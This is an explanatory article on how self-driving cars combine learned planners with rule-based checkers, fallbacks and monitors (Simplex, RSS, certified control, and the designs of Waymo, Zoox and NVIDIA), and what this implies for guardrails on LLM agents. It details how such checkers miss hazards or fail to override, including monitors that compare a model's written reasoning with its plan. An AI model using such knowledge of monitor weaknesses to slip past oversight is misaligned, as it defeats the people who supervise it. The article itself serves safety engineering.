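# Safety evidence from self-driving systems that combine learned components with hand-coded rules, and what it shows about guardrails on LLM agents

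## What is a self-driving system made of, and where do hand-coded rules sit in it?

A self-driving car uses software to do the steering, braking and watching that a human driver would otherwise do. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from large amounts of data. Many developers also put hand-written rules around the networks, such as not entering an intersection on a red light, staying off certain roads, and pulling over if a sensor fails. Waymo alone reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Few other systems built on neural networks have operated in the physical world for so long, with crash reports and recall filings that document their performance.

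Regulators call the complete self-driving system an automated driving system, or ADS. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as hardware and software that can make a vehicle "perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis". That task covers everything a driver does in real time, but not choosing the destination. Each ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its developer designed it for, such as road type, weather and time of day. When a part fails or the car reaches the edge of its ODD, the system needs a fallback, an alternative to continuing the trip as planned. Under the California definitions, an ADS's fallback ends in a "minimal risk condition", in practice a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash.

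With driver assistance, the car may steer and brake by itself, but a person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has that duty, and the system has to reach a safe stop without a driver's help.

### One approach to a school bus

American school buses make a good test case because the law about them is strict and looks simple. Yellow flashing lights mean that drivers should slow down and prepare to stop. Red flashing lights and an extended stop arm (a small stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus) mean that children are getting on or off. Drivers must then stop and wait until the red lights go off, the arm folds back and the bus begins to move, according to *School Bus Safety* from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Every state bans passing the bus at that point, and on an undivided highway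 the ban covers traffic in both directions. NHTSA's *Reducing the Illegal Passing of School Buses* notes that the wording of the law varies from state to state.

A self-driving car might be travelling at 35 miles per hour on a two-lane road when a bus is stopped 60 metres ahead with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The textbook design splits the work of driving into five stages, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

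The sensing stage collects raw measurements. Cameras record the colour of the lamps and the shape of the arm, lidar (a laser scanner) measures the distance to each surface, and radar measures how fast things move. The next stage receives pixels and a point cloud, both unlabelled.

Perception turns the measurements into a description of the scene. Commercial developers publish little about what their perception software passes on, but Autoware, an open-source driving project, publishes its interfaces in full. According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, the planner receives a list of detected objects, a grid of occupied and hidden areas, the state of each traffic light and, separately, the bare positions of obstacles, which it uses for emergency stops. For the bus, the ideal entry would read something like "school bus, 60 metres, standing still, red lights flashing, arm out". The last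 two items take extra work because, as Kapse observes, object detectors typically pass on only a box and a class label. Autoware's list has an entry for traffic-light states but none for stop arms, so a developer who wanted the car to obey the bus law would probably have to add one and train a network to fill it in.

Prediction estimates where everything will go next. The bus will probably stay put for several seconds, but the child on the kerb may walk out in front of it.

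Planning combines all this with the map, the route and the car's own motion to produce a trajectory, a list of future positions and speeds. In Autoware the list usually covers ten seconds, with an entry for every tenth of a second. If the car brakes at a gentle 3 metres per second squared, it stops in a little over five seconds, after travelling about 41 metres. It is then just under 20 metres short of the bus, and the remaining entries keep it there. Control converts the trajectory into brake and steering commands, and the cycle starts again with new measurements.

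Each stage of the chain depends on the output of the one before, so an early error can carry through to the end. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a bad path and possibly a collision. If perception reports the bus's arm as folded, the car drives past while children cross, even if prediction, planning and control all work as their engineers intended. Autoware's bare obstacle positions would not help much. They are enough to keep the car from hitting the bus, but a cloud of points contains no sign that the law forbids going round it.

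### Rules and learned components

An engineer could write the bus law directly as a rule. If the object ahead is a school bus, either its red lights are flashing or its arm is out, and no median divides the road, the car stops short of the bus and waits until the lights are off, the arm is in and the bus moves. The "if" part of such a rule is its predicate, a condition that is either true or false at any moment. Anyone on the team can read the rule, tests can cover every branch, and when the car stops, an engineer can point to the line of code that caused it.

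A learned planner is a network with a very large number of adjustable values. Training shifts those values until the network's output resembles recorded human driving (imitation learning) or earns high scores in simulation (reinforcement learning). The planner has no line of code for stopping at school buses, so if the car stops for them, it learned to do so from the examples or the scoring. If it fails to stop, engineers add examples or change the scoring, retrain the network, and then retest much more than bus stops, because retraining can also change how the car behaves elsewhere.

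Learned driving systems date back to at least 1989, when a research system named ALVINN steered with a small three-layer neural network that took in a road image of 30 by 32 units and some laser readings. Most of the industry still spent years on what Alex Kendall, head of the British developer Wayve, calls the classical robotics approach. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, he describes it as splitting the problem into components and largely engineering them by hand. Many systems adopted neural networks for perception early but kept hand-engineered planners for longer.

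Planners changed because driving involves a lot of negotiation that engineers found hard to write down as rules. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* says hand-coded systems struggle with merging, nudging past obstacles, giving way and scenes the designers didn't foresee, and that new features are awkward to add. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, says the company found that "codifying human values was really difficult". The bus rule covers the statute, but not a police officer waving traffic past a broken-down bus, or a bus parked in a depot with its arm stuck out. Each exception needs another clause, and the clauses start to interact. The interfaces between stages also drew complaints. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of learned planners by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), calls them brittle because perception can score well on its own tests while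 discarding something the planner needed.

Kendall's and Elluswamy's companies sell learned systems, and Understanding AI suspects both of playing down how much structure their software retains. There are also serious arguments against learned planners. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) points out that their training does not explicitly encode traffic law, so compliance is either a by-product of the data or the result of a filter added afterwards. Autoware's developers themselves note that a network that imitates people will also imitate those who roll through stop signs. Networks also pick up shortcuts. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), which returns control of the trajectory to complete textbook planners, cites earlier findings that learned planners copy the expert's previous action or rely too heavily on the car's own speed and position. A planner that copies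 the previous action would tend to keep moving as it approached the bus, because it was already moving.

So the hand-written rules mostly still exist, but in different parts of the system. Developers often describe the newer systems as "end-to-end", meaning they train all the components together towards good driving. Many such systems still produce explicit objects, maps and candidate trajectories along the way, as Guan and colleagues stress, so an end-to-end system need not be a single opaque network from camera to brake. Rules can take these intermediate outputs as input.

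### Where a rule can sit

The most obvious place for a hand-coded rule is inside the planner. Autoware's default planner is still rule-based, with separate modules for crosswalks, stop lines and traffic lights. The traffic-light module looks up the state of each light on the path and, if it is red, plans a speed that reaches zero at the stop line. A school-bus module would similarly add a stop point before the bus when the predicate is true. Because the rule shapes the plan from the start, the car brakes early and smoothly. A fully learned planner has nowhere to add such a module, so the nearest equivalent is to train or score the network against the rule, which makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

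A rule can also check a plan that another component has made. This works far better on trajectories than on raw steering commands, because a list of positions can be compared with the map, while a steering angle by itself shows little about where the car will end up. For the bus, a simple rule can reject the plan if any of the hundred points lies beyond the bus while its arm is out. The checker doesn't need to be able to drive. Autoware has written a library of such checks, covering vehicle limits, map boundaries, traffic lights and crosswalks, but Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* lists it as not yet running in the current release, which uses a simpler validator. A checker that enforces rules isn't necessarily hand-coded; Waymo, for example, describes its own validation layer as "AI-based".

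A check can miss a hazard and let a dangerous plan through, or raise a false alarm and block a safe one. Suppose perception gives a probability that a bus's stop arm is out. If the check blocks the plan at 20 per cent, the car will stop for parked buses and odd reflections, perhaps with traffic close behind. If the threshold is 90 per cent, the car will sometimes drive past a real stop arm half hidden by a tree. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, and only better perception reduces both. Guan and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for safety monitors in general, where a monitor that is too strict leaves the car stopped or crawling and one that is too loose catches too little.

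When a check rejects a plan, the car still has to do something, and a rule can provide the fallback. Guan and colleagues mention conservative braking and rule-based lane keeping as options, but which one is right depends on the situation. Autoware's developers have written a spare planner that follows the centre of the lane, which seems sensible if the main planner fails on an empty road. But a car meeting the bus from the opposite direction would drive straight past the open arm, unless the traffic rule also applied to the fallback. That car should brake to a stop, though stopping would be the wrong fallback on a railway crossing.

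Other rules limit where and when the car may drive, so they act before it meets a bus. A developer could keep its cars off school routes between seven and nine on school mornings. This rule needs a clock, a calendar and a map, so it holds even if every camera on the car would have misread the stop arm. Rules in this position depend less on perception than rules anywhere else in the system. They also reduce service, which companies are reluctant to accept. When the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stand down during school-bus hours, the company declined, as Koopman recounts in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Waymo believed a software update had dealt with the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Officials can also impose such limits. The California rules provide for emergency messages that mark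 out an area, which the manufacturer must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid.

The last option is a rule that calls a person. If the system cannot determine whether the predicate is true, the car stops and sends a question to remote assistants, staff who can give information or suggest what to do next. Under California's definitions, anyone who steers or brakes the car remotely is a remote driver, not a remote assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, describes one such exchange. A Waymo car in Austin had stopped for a bus and sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the remote assistant wrongly answered no. The account does not state whether a hand-written or a learned condition triggered the question. Either way, a person then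 judges whether the predicate is true, and that person can also be wrong.

### The same arrangement around language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text, and an LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it run code, move files or send messages. Like car developers, developers of these agents rely on a capable learned component that nobody can fully inspect, and they use a similar remedy. A guardrail is a check outside the model that can block or change what the agent does, and the guardrails discussed here are mostly rules. If an office agent tries to email a payroll file, for example, a rule can check the recipients before the message is sent. If any address is outside the company, the rule blocks the message and asks an employee. The address is easy to check, like the clock and the map. Whether some other attachment is confidential is harder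 to check, like the stop arm, because something has to interpret the content before the rule can apply. Cars with such rules around learned components have been on public roads for years, while guardrails on LLM agents have a much shorter history. How much can we learn from the cars' safety record about whether rules can keep LLM agents safe?

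## How does a rule layer check and override a learned driver?

For a rule to veto a learned planner, other software has to check every plan against the rule before the car carries it out, and has to drive the car when a plan fails the check. Engineers call the usual arrangement a doer/checker architecture. The doer is the complex component, here the learned planner, which proposes what the car should do next. The checker is a simpler, separate component that approves or rejects each proposal.

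*Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a Carnegie Mellon University patent (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), allows the doer to fail in any way, even maliciously. The checker examines only the doer's output, so it doesn't matter how the doer arrived at a bad plan. That suits neural networks, which nobody can fully inspect. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on such designs (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), adds that engineers can change the doer without verifying the checker again, which would save a lot of work for a developer who retrains the planner every few weeks.

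A small checker also reduces the initial work of verification. Proving that software meets its specification takes a great deal of work. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, where about 10,000 lines of code took some 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years. A perception network is even harder to verify because there is no specification to check it against. Developers use learning because nobody can write down which pixels make up a pedestrian. Proving a small checker correct is at least manageable, but the planner still has to be reliable, or the checker will keep rejecting its plans and the car will keep stopping.

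### Why checking a plan can be easier than finding one

A planner has to search through possible sequences of actions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculate in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a planner choosing among ten sideways and ten forward accelerations has 100 options at each step. Every further step multiplies the number of possible sequences by 100, so ten steps give a hundred billion billion. Instead of trying them all, planners use random sampling, learned guesses and other shortcuts, which make the planners hard to verify.

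The checker receives one finished path. In the patent by Koopman and colleagues, it follows that path cell by cell on a grid map of the surroundings and rejects the plan if any cell along the path contains an obstacle. A typical Autoware trajectory has about a hundred points to check, regardless of how long the planner took to find them.

The check depends on an accurate grid, and the patent assumes that the map contains enough information to represent every obstacle. If the perception software leaves out a pedestrian, the checker treats those cells as free and passes the plan. Checking a plan is much easier than producing one, but it isn't obviously easier than detecting the obstacles in the first place.

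### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

The idea is older than today's self-driving cars. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents a design meant to let engineers upgrade control software while the plant is running, and demonstrates it on a process used to make semiconductors. A Simplex system has an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that performs worse but that engineers trust, and switching logic that chooses which one is in charge.

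The difficult part is deciding when to switch, because waiting until the system breaks a safety rule is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't yet broken the rule against hitting walls, but no controller can prevent the crash.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of state. An admissible state satisfies all the safety constraints at that moment. A recoverable state is an admissible one from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on. The system has to switch to the trusted controller while the state is still recoverable.

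Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), and its trusted controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, which is 50 metres. Every position short of the wall is admissible, but at this speed only those at least 50 metres away are recoverable. If the switching logic runs ten times a second, it has to switch before the car is 50 metres away, because otherwise the advanced controller keeps driving for another tenth of a second until the next check. If that controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared in that time, the car covers 2 metres, reaches 20.3 metres per second and then needs 51.5 metres to stop. The logic therefore has to switch at about 53.5 metres.

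*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test of whether the system would stay safe if the advanced controller ran for one more interval and the trusted controller ran from then on. If so, the advanced controller may continue.

An automatic system on the F-16 applies the same principle to a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The system only had to work out that the aircraft was about to hit the ground and that a pull-up would still work; it did not have to detect that the pilot was unconscious.

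In traffic, the states a car can recover from depend on what other drivers do, as well as on fixed obstacles such as walls. Computing these states is a large part of the engineering. Engineers can work out simple approximations in advance, which are quick to apply but tend to make the system switch away from the learned driver earlier than it needs to. They can also do more of the calculation while the car drives, which takes computing time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) surveys both approaches, including designs that fall back on a stored safe manoeuvre if the calculation doesn't finish in time.

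### A following distance with a proof

The best-known attempt to write such a condition for traffic is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. They started from the legal duty of care and expressed five common-sense rules mathematically, including not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, provided that other road users behave within reasonable limits. It can't prevent every crash, because a car hemmed in on a motorway can do nothing if another car swerves into it.

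The rule for following another car in the same lane is the simplest part. It uses six quantities:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, which has to keep the distance.
- v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time, before it starts to brake.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
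- b_max is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

The rule is based on the worst case within those limits, in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_max while the rear car keeps accelerating at rate a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b_min.

During the response time the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ², and its speed rises to v_r + ρ·a. Braking from that speed takes a further (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min). Meanwhile the front car travels v_f² / (2·b_max) before it stops. For the rear car to stop behind it, the gap at the start has to make up the difference between the two stopping distances:

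d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Comparing the final positions is enough because the proof assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max. After the two cars reach the same speed, the front one is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, ρ is half a second, and a, b_min and b_max are 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.4 metres during the response time and reaches 21.5 metres per second. It then needs another 57.8 metres to stop, which brings its total to 68.2 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the required gap is about 43 metres.

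RSS also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too small. It may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b_min* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. This has the same form as the Simplex test, with one more interval of the worst permitted behaviour followed by trusted braking. The proof is by induction, starting from the fact that the gap must become unsafe before any rear-end crash. From the moment it first does, the required response either restores a safe gap or stops the car in time, and the argument then repeats from a safe state. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reproduced the result in KeYmaera X, a program that checks such proofs mechanically.

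Now suppose the perception software measures the front car's speed as 22 metres per second when it is really 20. The formula then gives the front car a stopping distance of 30.3 metres instead of 25, and the required gap falls to about 38 metres. A rear car 40 metres behind passes the check. If the front car then brakes as hard as the rule allows for, it stops 65 metres ahead of where the rear car was at the start. The rear car needs 68.2 metres to stop, so in the worst case it hits the front car at about 5 metres per second, or 11 miles per hour. This can happen even though the checker has no bug and the proof is valid, because the proof was applied using the wrong speed for the front car.

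The braking values matter just as much as the speeds. Here is the same situation with one value changed at a time:

| What changes | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 m |
| Front car's speed misread as 22 m/s | 38 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s², not 8 | 48 m |
| Rear car can only manage 3 m/s², not 4 | 62 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 68 m |

The rear car can't determine how good the front car's brakes are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and treat the values as reasonable assumptions that regulators should set. A higher b_max makes the assumption more likely to hold but also makes the car drive more cautiously. In the extreme case, shown in the last row, the car has to treat every moving vehicle as stationary.

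Developers can also add distance to allow for small sensor errors, as *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), a paper defending RSS, describes. If a reading of the front car's speed may be up to 2 metres per second too high, the checker can subtract 2 from every such reading. With both cars at 20 metres per second, the required gap then rises from 43 metres to about 48, and the misreading above does no harm. This margin only works for errors with a known maximum size, so it doesn't help when the perception software misses the front car altogether and there is no reading to correct.

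### Certified control: making the planner show its evidence

If the planner and the checker use the same perception software, both fail when it misses an object. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and Simplex wasn't designed to handle it. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extends Simplex to handle physical damage as well as software faults, but it still assumes that sensors and actuators don't fail.

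One remedy is to give the checker a simple perception system of its own. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that runs a conventional lidar algorithm alongside the neural networks. Its developers proved that the algorithm detects every obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. From this they can derive a maximum speed at which the car can stop for anything the algorithm is certain to detect. However, the algorithm detects only that something is there, and the only response is a full stop. It could save a pedestrian whom the networks had missed, but like Autoware's bare obstacle positions, it would not help the car obey a school bus's stop arm.

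Jackson and colleagues considered a monitor with simplified perception but rejected it. They want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant (it steps in only when it has to) and sensitive (it catches real hazards across normal driving), and they argue that a conventional monitor can't be all three at once. Their example is snow, which produces lidar reflections close to the car. A monitor that brakes only if at least a tenth of the lidar points are nearby could miss a motorcycle, which may cover less of the view than that. With a much lower threshold, the car would stop for snowflakes. An algorithm that told snow from solid objects would help with both problems, but it would make the monitor too complicated to verify.

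Their alternative, certified control, leaves the difficult interpretation to the main system. With each proposed action, the main system must submit a certificate containing sensor readings that support the action and, if needed, an explanation of what they show. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main system can choose which readings to submit but can't alter or invent them. A small monitor then runs a fixed set of checks on the certificate.

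When the car is driving straight ahead in snow, the main system removes the lidar points that look like snowflakes and puts the rest in the certificate. Each remaining point is physical evidence that a laser beam reached it unobstructed. The monitor checks that no point is closer than the car's stopping distance, that the points extend to the edges of the lane, and that no two neighbouring points are too far apart. If all three checks pass, nothing wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance.

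Leaving an obstacle out of the certificate doesn't help the main system pass the check, because the missing points leave a hole. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the main system had correctly filtered out the confetti. When the researchers altered the filter so that it also removed some plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the monitor rejected the result. In the full design, a simpler controller then brings the car to a safe stop, according to MIT CSAIL's *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*.

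The monitor had 32 lines of code, which the team verified by hand, while the software that prepared the certificate had 2,162. This slightly overstates the difference, because 2,064 of the 2,162 lines belong to two general-purpose libraries. But the main system in the test contained no machine learning, and a real perception network would make the difference far larger.

With certified control, checking whether the lane is physically clear no longer depends on a large, unverifiable perception system, though it still depends on the sensors and brakes. The certificate covers only the size and position of objects, so the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and a tall, very thin obstacle can fit between the points. The team built another certificate for where the lane runs, in which the monitor checks that the proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance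 apart and consistent with the camera image, but they hadn't verified its code.

Compliance with traffic law is even harder to check, because it doesn't show up in lidar points. To confirm that a school bus's stop arm is folded, the monitor would have to interpret a camera image, which certified control was meant to make unnecessary. A network that maps camera images directly to steering commands may also produce no intermediate evidence for the monitor to check. And since the monitor rejects whatever the main system fails to justify, a bug in preparing the certificate can stop a car on a clear road.

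### What a real guarantee requires

A checker can guarantee something about a car on the road only if its rule and inputs are correct, the override takes effect in time, and the fallback is safe. A proof usually covers only some of these conditions.

Even a short rule can be wrong in a way that is easy to overlook. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the RSS following distance fails to prevent some crashes. The formula compares where the cars stop, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second, able to brake at 8 metres per second squared, comes up behind a lorry doing 20 that can only brake at 4. With the other values as before, the formula requires about 27 metres. A gap of 28 metres satisfies it, but the car needs nearly 29 to avoid hitting the lorry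 before they stop. The original proof is valid under its assumption that the front car brakes harder, but on real roads the faster car behind may have the better brakes. The paper gives an extended formula for these cases. It took two years and an outside team to find this gap in a one-line rule, and a complete traffic code would be much longer.

Besides camera and lidar data, the checker needs accurate information about the car's braking and grip. Brakes overheat, tyres wear, and a car following another through snow can have less grip if its wheels are just outside the cleared tracks. Wang and colleagues note that the set of recoverable states depends on the vehicle and its condition, so a failure that changes how the vehicle responds may make the old set invalid. If the checker overestimates how well the car can brake, its result can be wrong even when its data about the car ahead is accurate.

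Once the rule layer detects a conflict, it needs enough time and authority to override the planner. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several monitors in an encounter with animals crossing the road. The RSS monitor detected the conflict and requested braking but could not impose it. The software that chose between proposals scored the planner's original plan higher and kept following it. The car braked later and still hit the animals. A warning can also come too late to help. *Dual Stress* (2026) tests a warning signal that reflects how close the controller is to running out of ways to escape, rather than how near the obstacle is. This is close to what Simplex requires of its switching logic, but the signal gives no warning when a threat develops too quickly to register within the controller's planning horizon.

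A crashed computer sends no warning, so in the patent by Koopman and colleagues, a missing or outdated command counts as a failure. The car switches to the backup if no valid command arrives within a set time.

The patent recommends that every backup plan end with the car stopped within the area its sensors already cover. A plan that steered round a fallen tree and returned to normal speed might meet a boulder that was out of sensor range when the manoeuvre began, and by then the car may be going too fast to stop. The patent's design also includes a checker for the backup planner. This removes a weakness of Simplex, which depends entirely on a trusted controller that nothing checks. If both planners fail, the system simply applies the brakes and cuts the throttle.

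### Missed hazards and false alarms

A rule that always assumed the worst of these conditions would require very long following distances. Koopman and colleagues calculate the gap needed when both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour) and the front car has good brakes on a good surface. The rear car needs 27 metres if it can count on braking at about 6 metres per second squared, but 682 metres on ice, where it can perhaps count on only 0.5. A rule with one fixed distance would have to require 682 metres even on a dry summer day, which would be impractical for passengers and nearby drivers.

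They propose dividing the ODD into many smaller domains, each with its own limits on conditions such as grip and slope, and proving the rule separately for each. The car keeps a short gap on flat, dry tarmac and switches to the cautious values before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. This seems sensible, but it leaves uncertainty about whether the car has selected the right domain. Engineers can work on that problem, but a car that wrongly selects the dry-road domain will still apply a proven rule with the wrong numbers.

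A checker can also tolerate small violations. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) used a monitor backed by a formal proof, but found that disturbances made it hard for a vehicle to satisfy the monitor all the time. If the fallback slows the car at each small violation, the car can't drive efficiently. They added green, yellow and red zones. In the yellow zone, the car no longer satisfies the long-term condition, but a short-term prediction shows no collision, so the neural network stays in control. The fallback takes over only in the red zone. This reduces needless interventions but gives up some of the long-term guarantee, and it still assumes an accurate model of the car.

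*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) shows how bad the trade-off between catching unsafe plans and avoiding false alarms can be. It tests monitors on driving models that write out their reasoning before they produce a trajectory. In a set of 100 plans, 9 were unsafe, and conventional safety monitors flagged between 0 and 4 of them. Other monitors used a second AI model to judge whether the trajectory matched the written reasoning. Without lane information, these flagged 5 or 6 of the unsafe plans but also raised false alarms on 28 to 44 of the 91 safe ones. With lane information, they flagged more of the unsafe plans, and false alarms fell to between 18 and 38.

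Even so, with at least 18 false alarms and at most 9 real ones, at least two thirds of the alarms were false. Unsafe plans are presumably much rarer in ordinary driving than 9 in 100, so an even larger share of alarms would be false on the road. A car that braked hard for each of those alarms would endanger the traffic behind it.

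## How do the main developers combine rules and learning today?

Most developers that have described their designs now use a neural network to propose the car's path and a separate component to check it. The designs differ in what that component is, how much of it engineers wrote by hand, and whether it perceives the road independently. Much of what outsiders know comes from company blog posts and product pages, which are partly advertising and rarely detailed enough to show which parts are hand-coded.

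### Waymo's AI-based checker

Waymo published a long account of its architecture in December 2025. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) linked the timing to several fatal incidents involving pets. A Waymo spokesperson denied that the post was a response to bad press and said the company wanted to show AI specialists how its technology differed from its competitors'.

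Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a driving model with three main parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and reacts quickly. A vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, works on rare and complicated scenes. For example, geometry alone would let the car drive past a burning vehicle if the lanes were clear, but the vision-language model can prompt it to turn round or take another route. A "world decoder" uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories.

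Waymo trains these parts together, so an error in the final trajectory leads to adjustments in all of them. The parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers that get their meaning from training and that people can't read directly. But the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a form that ordinary software can use. Waymo says it keeps these outputs partly to allow safety checks while the car is driving.

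A separate validation layer then checks every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". In August 2026, Waymo called this layer a "separate, AI-based safety system", whereas a textbook doer/checker design would use a small hand-written program. The layer's techniques include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. If a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer is supposed to act as a "hard backstop".

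At least two quite different designs fit this description. Engineers may have written the limits by hand, such as never entering an intersection on red, and used networks only to work out whether a trajectory would break them. Or a network may have learned to score trajectories for legality and risk, with engineers setting the score at which the layer rejects a plan. Waymo hasn't said which design is closer to its own, and the layer could easily combine the two.

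Waymo's checker is itself AI-based, so the common picture of a neural network wrapped in hand-written rules is misleading for Waymo, and nobody can credit its crash record to hand-written rules alone. A trained network is too complex for anyone to verify by hand, unlike Jackson and colleagues' 32-line monitor. But a learned checker may be able to evaluate conditions that a short program can't, such as whether a school bus has its stop arm out.

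It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo calls it independent, but in the December account the world decoder generates both the trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, or on the driving model's list of objects, it would also miss any pedestrian the model left off that list. Waymo may feed the layer other data, but neither post describes any. The posts also don't cover what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory, or how often that happens.

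Waymo's offline checks raise a similar doubt. The company uses a network called the Critic to review its cars' driving, so that the driver doesn't evaluate itself. But it builds the driver and the Critic from the same foundation model, so both could fail to recognize some of the same problems.

### Checkers and backups with their own perception

Zoox, which designs and operates its own robotaxis, is more specific about how its safety check is independent. Its safety case framework (Zoox, 2026) describes an extra collision-checking layer that evaluates the main system's planned trajectory "using its own perception and algorithms" and intervenes if the plan isn't safe. The Next Web (2026) describes this as a veto and calls it "genuinely unusual". The two perception systems could still fail together, for example if both depended on the same dirty sensor, but a bug in the main perception network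 shouldn't disable the checker's perception.

This checker doesn't seem to be purely hand-coded either. A 2024 Zoox job advert, *Senior Machine Learning Engineer*, describes a collision avoidance system that runs in parallel with the main AI and processes raw sensor data with a mixture of "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning". The advert and the framework probably refer to the same component, though they use different names and are two years apart.

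The checker also only looks for collisions along the planned path. Neither description suggests that it would stop the car from passing a school bus if the lane beside the bus was clear. Zoox expects the main planner to follow traffic law, and it tracks rules-of-the-road measures when deciding whether to release new software. This tracking is useful, but it happens before release, so it can't catch a particular illegal plan on the road.

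If the robotaxi can't resolve a situation, it can request help from remote staff, who approve or suggest a route but don't drive. Zoox doesn't specify what the collision checker does when it intervenes, though it probably brakes. Axios notes in *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) that the framework reflects the company's own methodology and assumptions and isn't an independent certification.

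NVIDIA, the chipmaker, which also sells driving software to car companies, has the design closest of these to the Simplex architecture. Its DRIVE AV product pairs an end-to-end stack with a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". The end-to-end stack runs Alpamayo, a model that chooses what the car should do and can also put its reasoning about a scene into words. NVIDIA says the second, "classical" stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. That stack can therefore apparently drive the car as well as check the end-to-end stack.

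In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" switches between the two stacks and returns to the simpler one when the system isn't very confident in a situation (TechInformed, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push*). Simplex instead switches based on whether the car can still recover, regardless of the advanced controller's confidence. A switch based only on confidence would leave a network in charge if it was very confident that a road was empty when someone was standing in it. The evaluator may well test other things too, but Huang didn't mention any in this description.

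NVIDIA has been more open than most developers about its hand-written rules. In June 2026 it said that its guardrails for AI use "deterministic, rule-based functions", and it listed automatic emergency braking and collision warnings in the same layer. Its product pages from November 2026 contain less detail. *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing Alpamayo with "independent safety checks", and the Alpamayo page adds runtime monitoring, but neither page explains how the checks or the monitoring work.

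The final fallback depends on the product. According to NVIDIA's 2025 safety report, if sudden heavy rain affects the sensors, for example, the system is designed to hand control to the driver, or to stop safely if it detects significant danger. Handing over is reasonable in the CLA, where NVIDIA's software only assists a driver, but a robotaxi's backup stack must be able to stop safely by itself.

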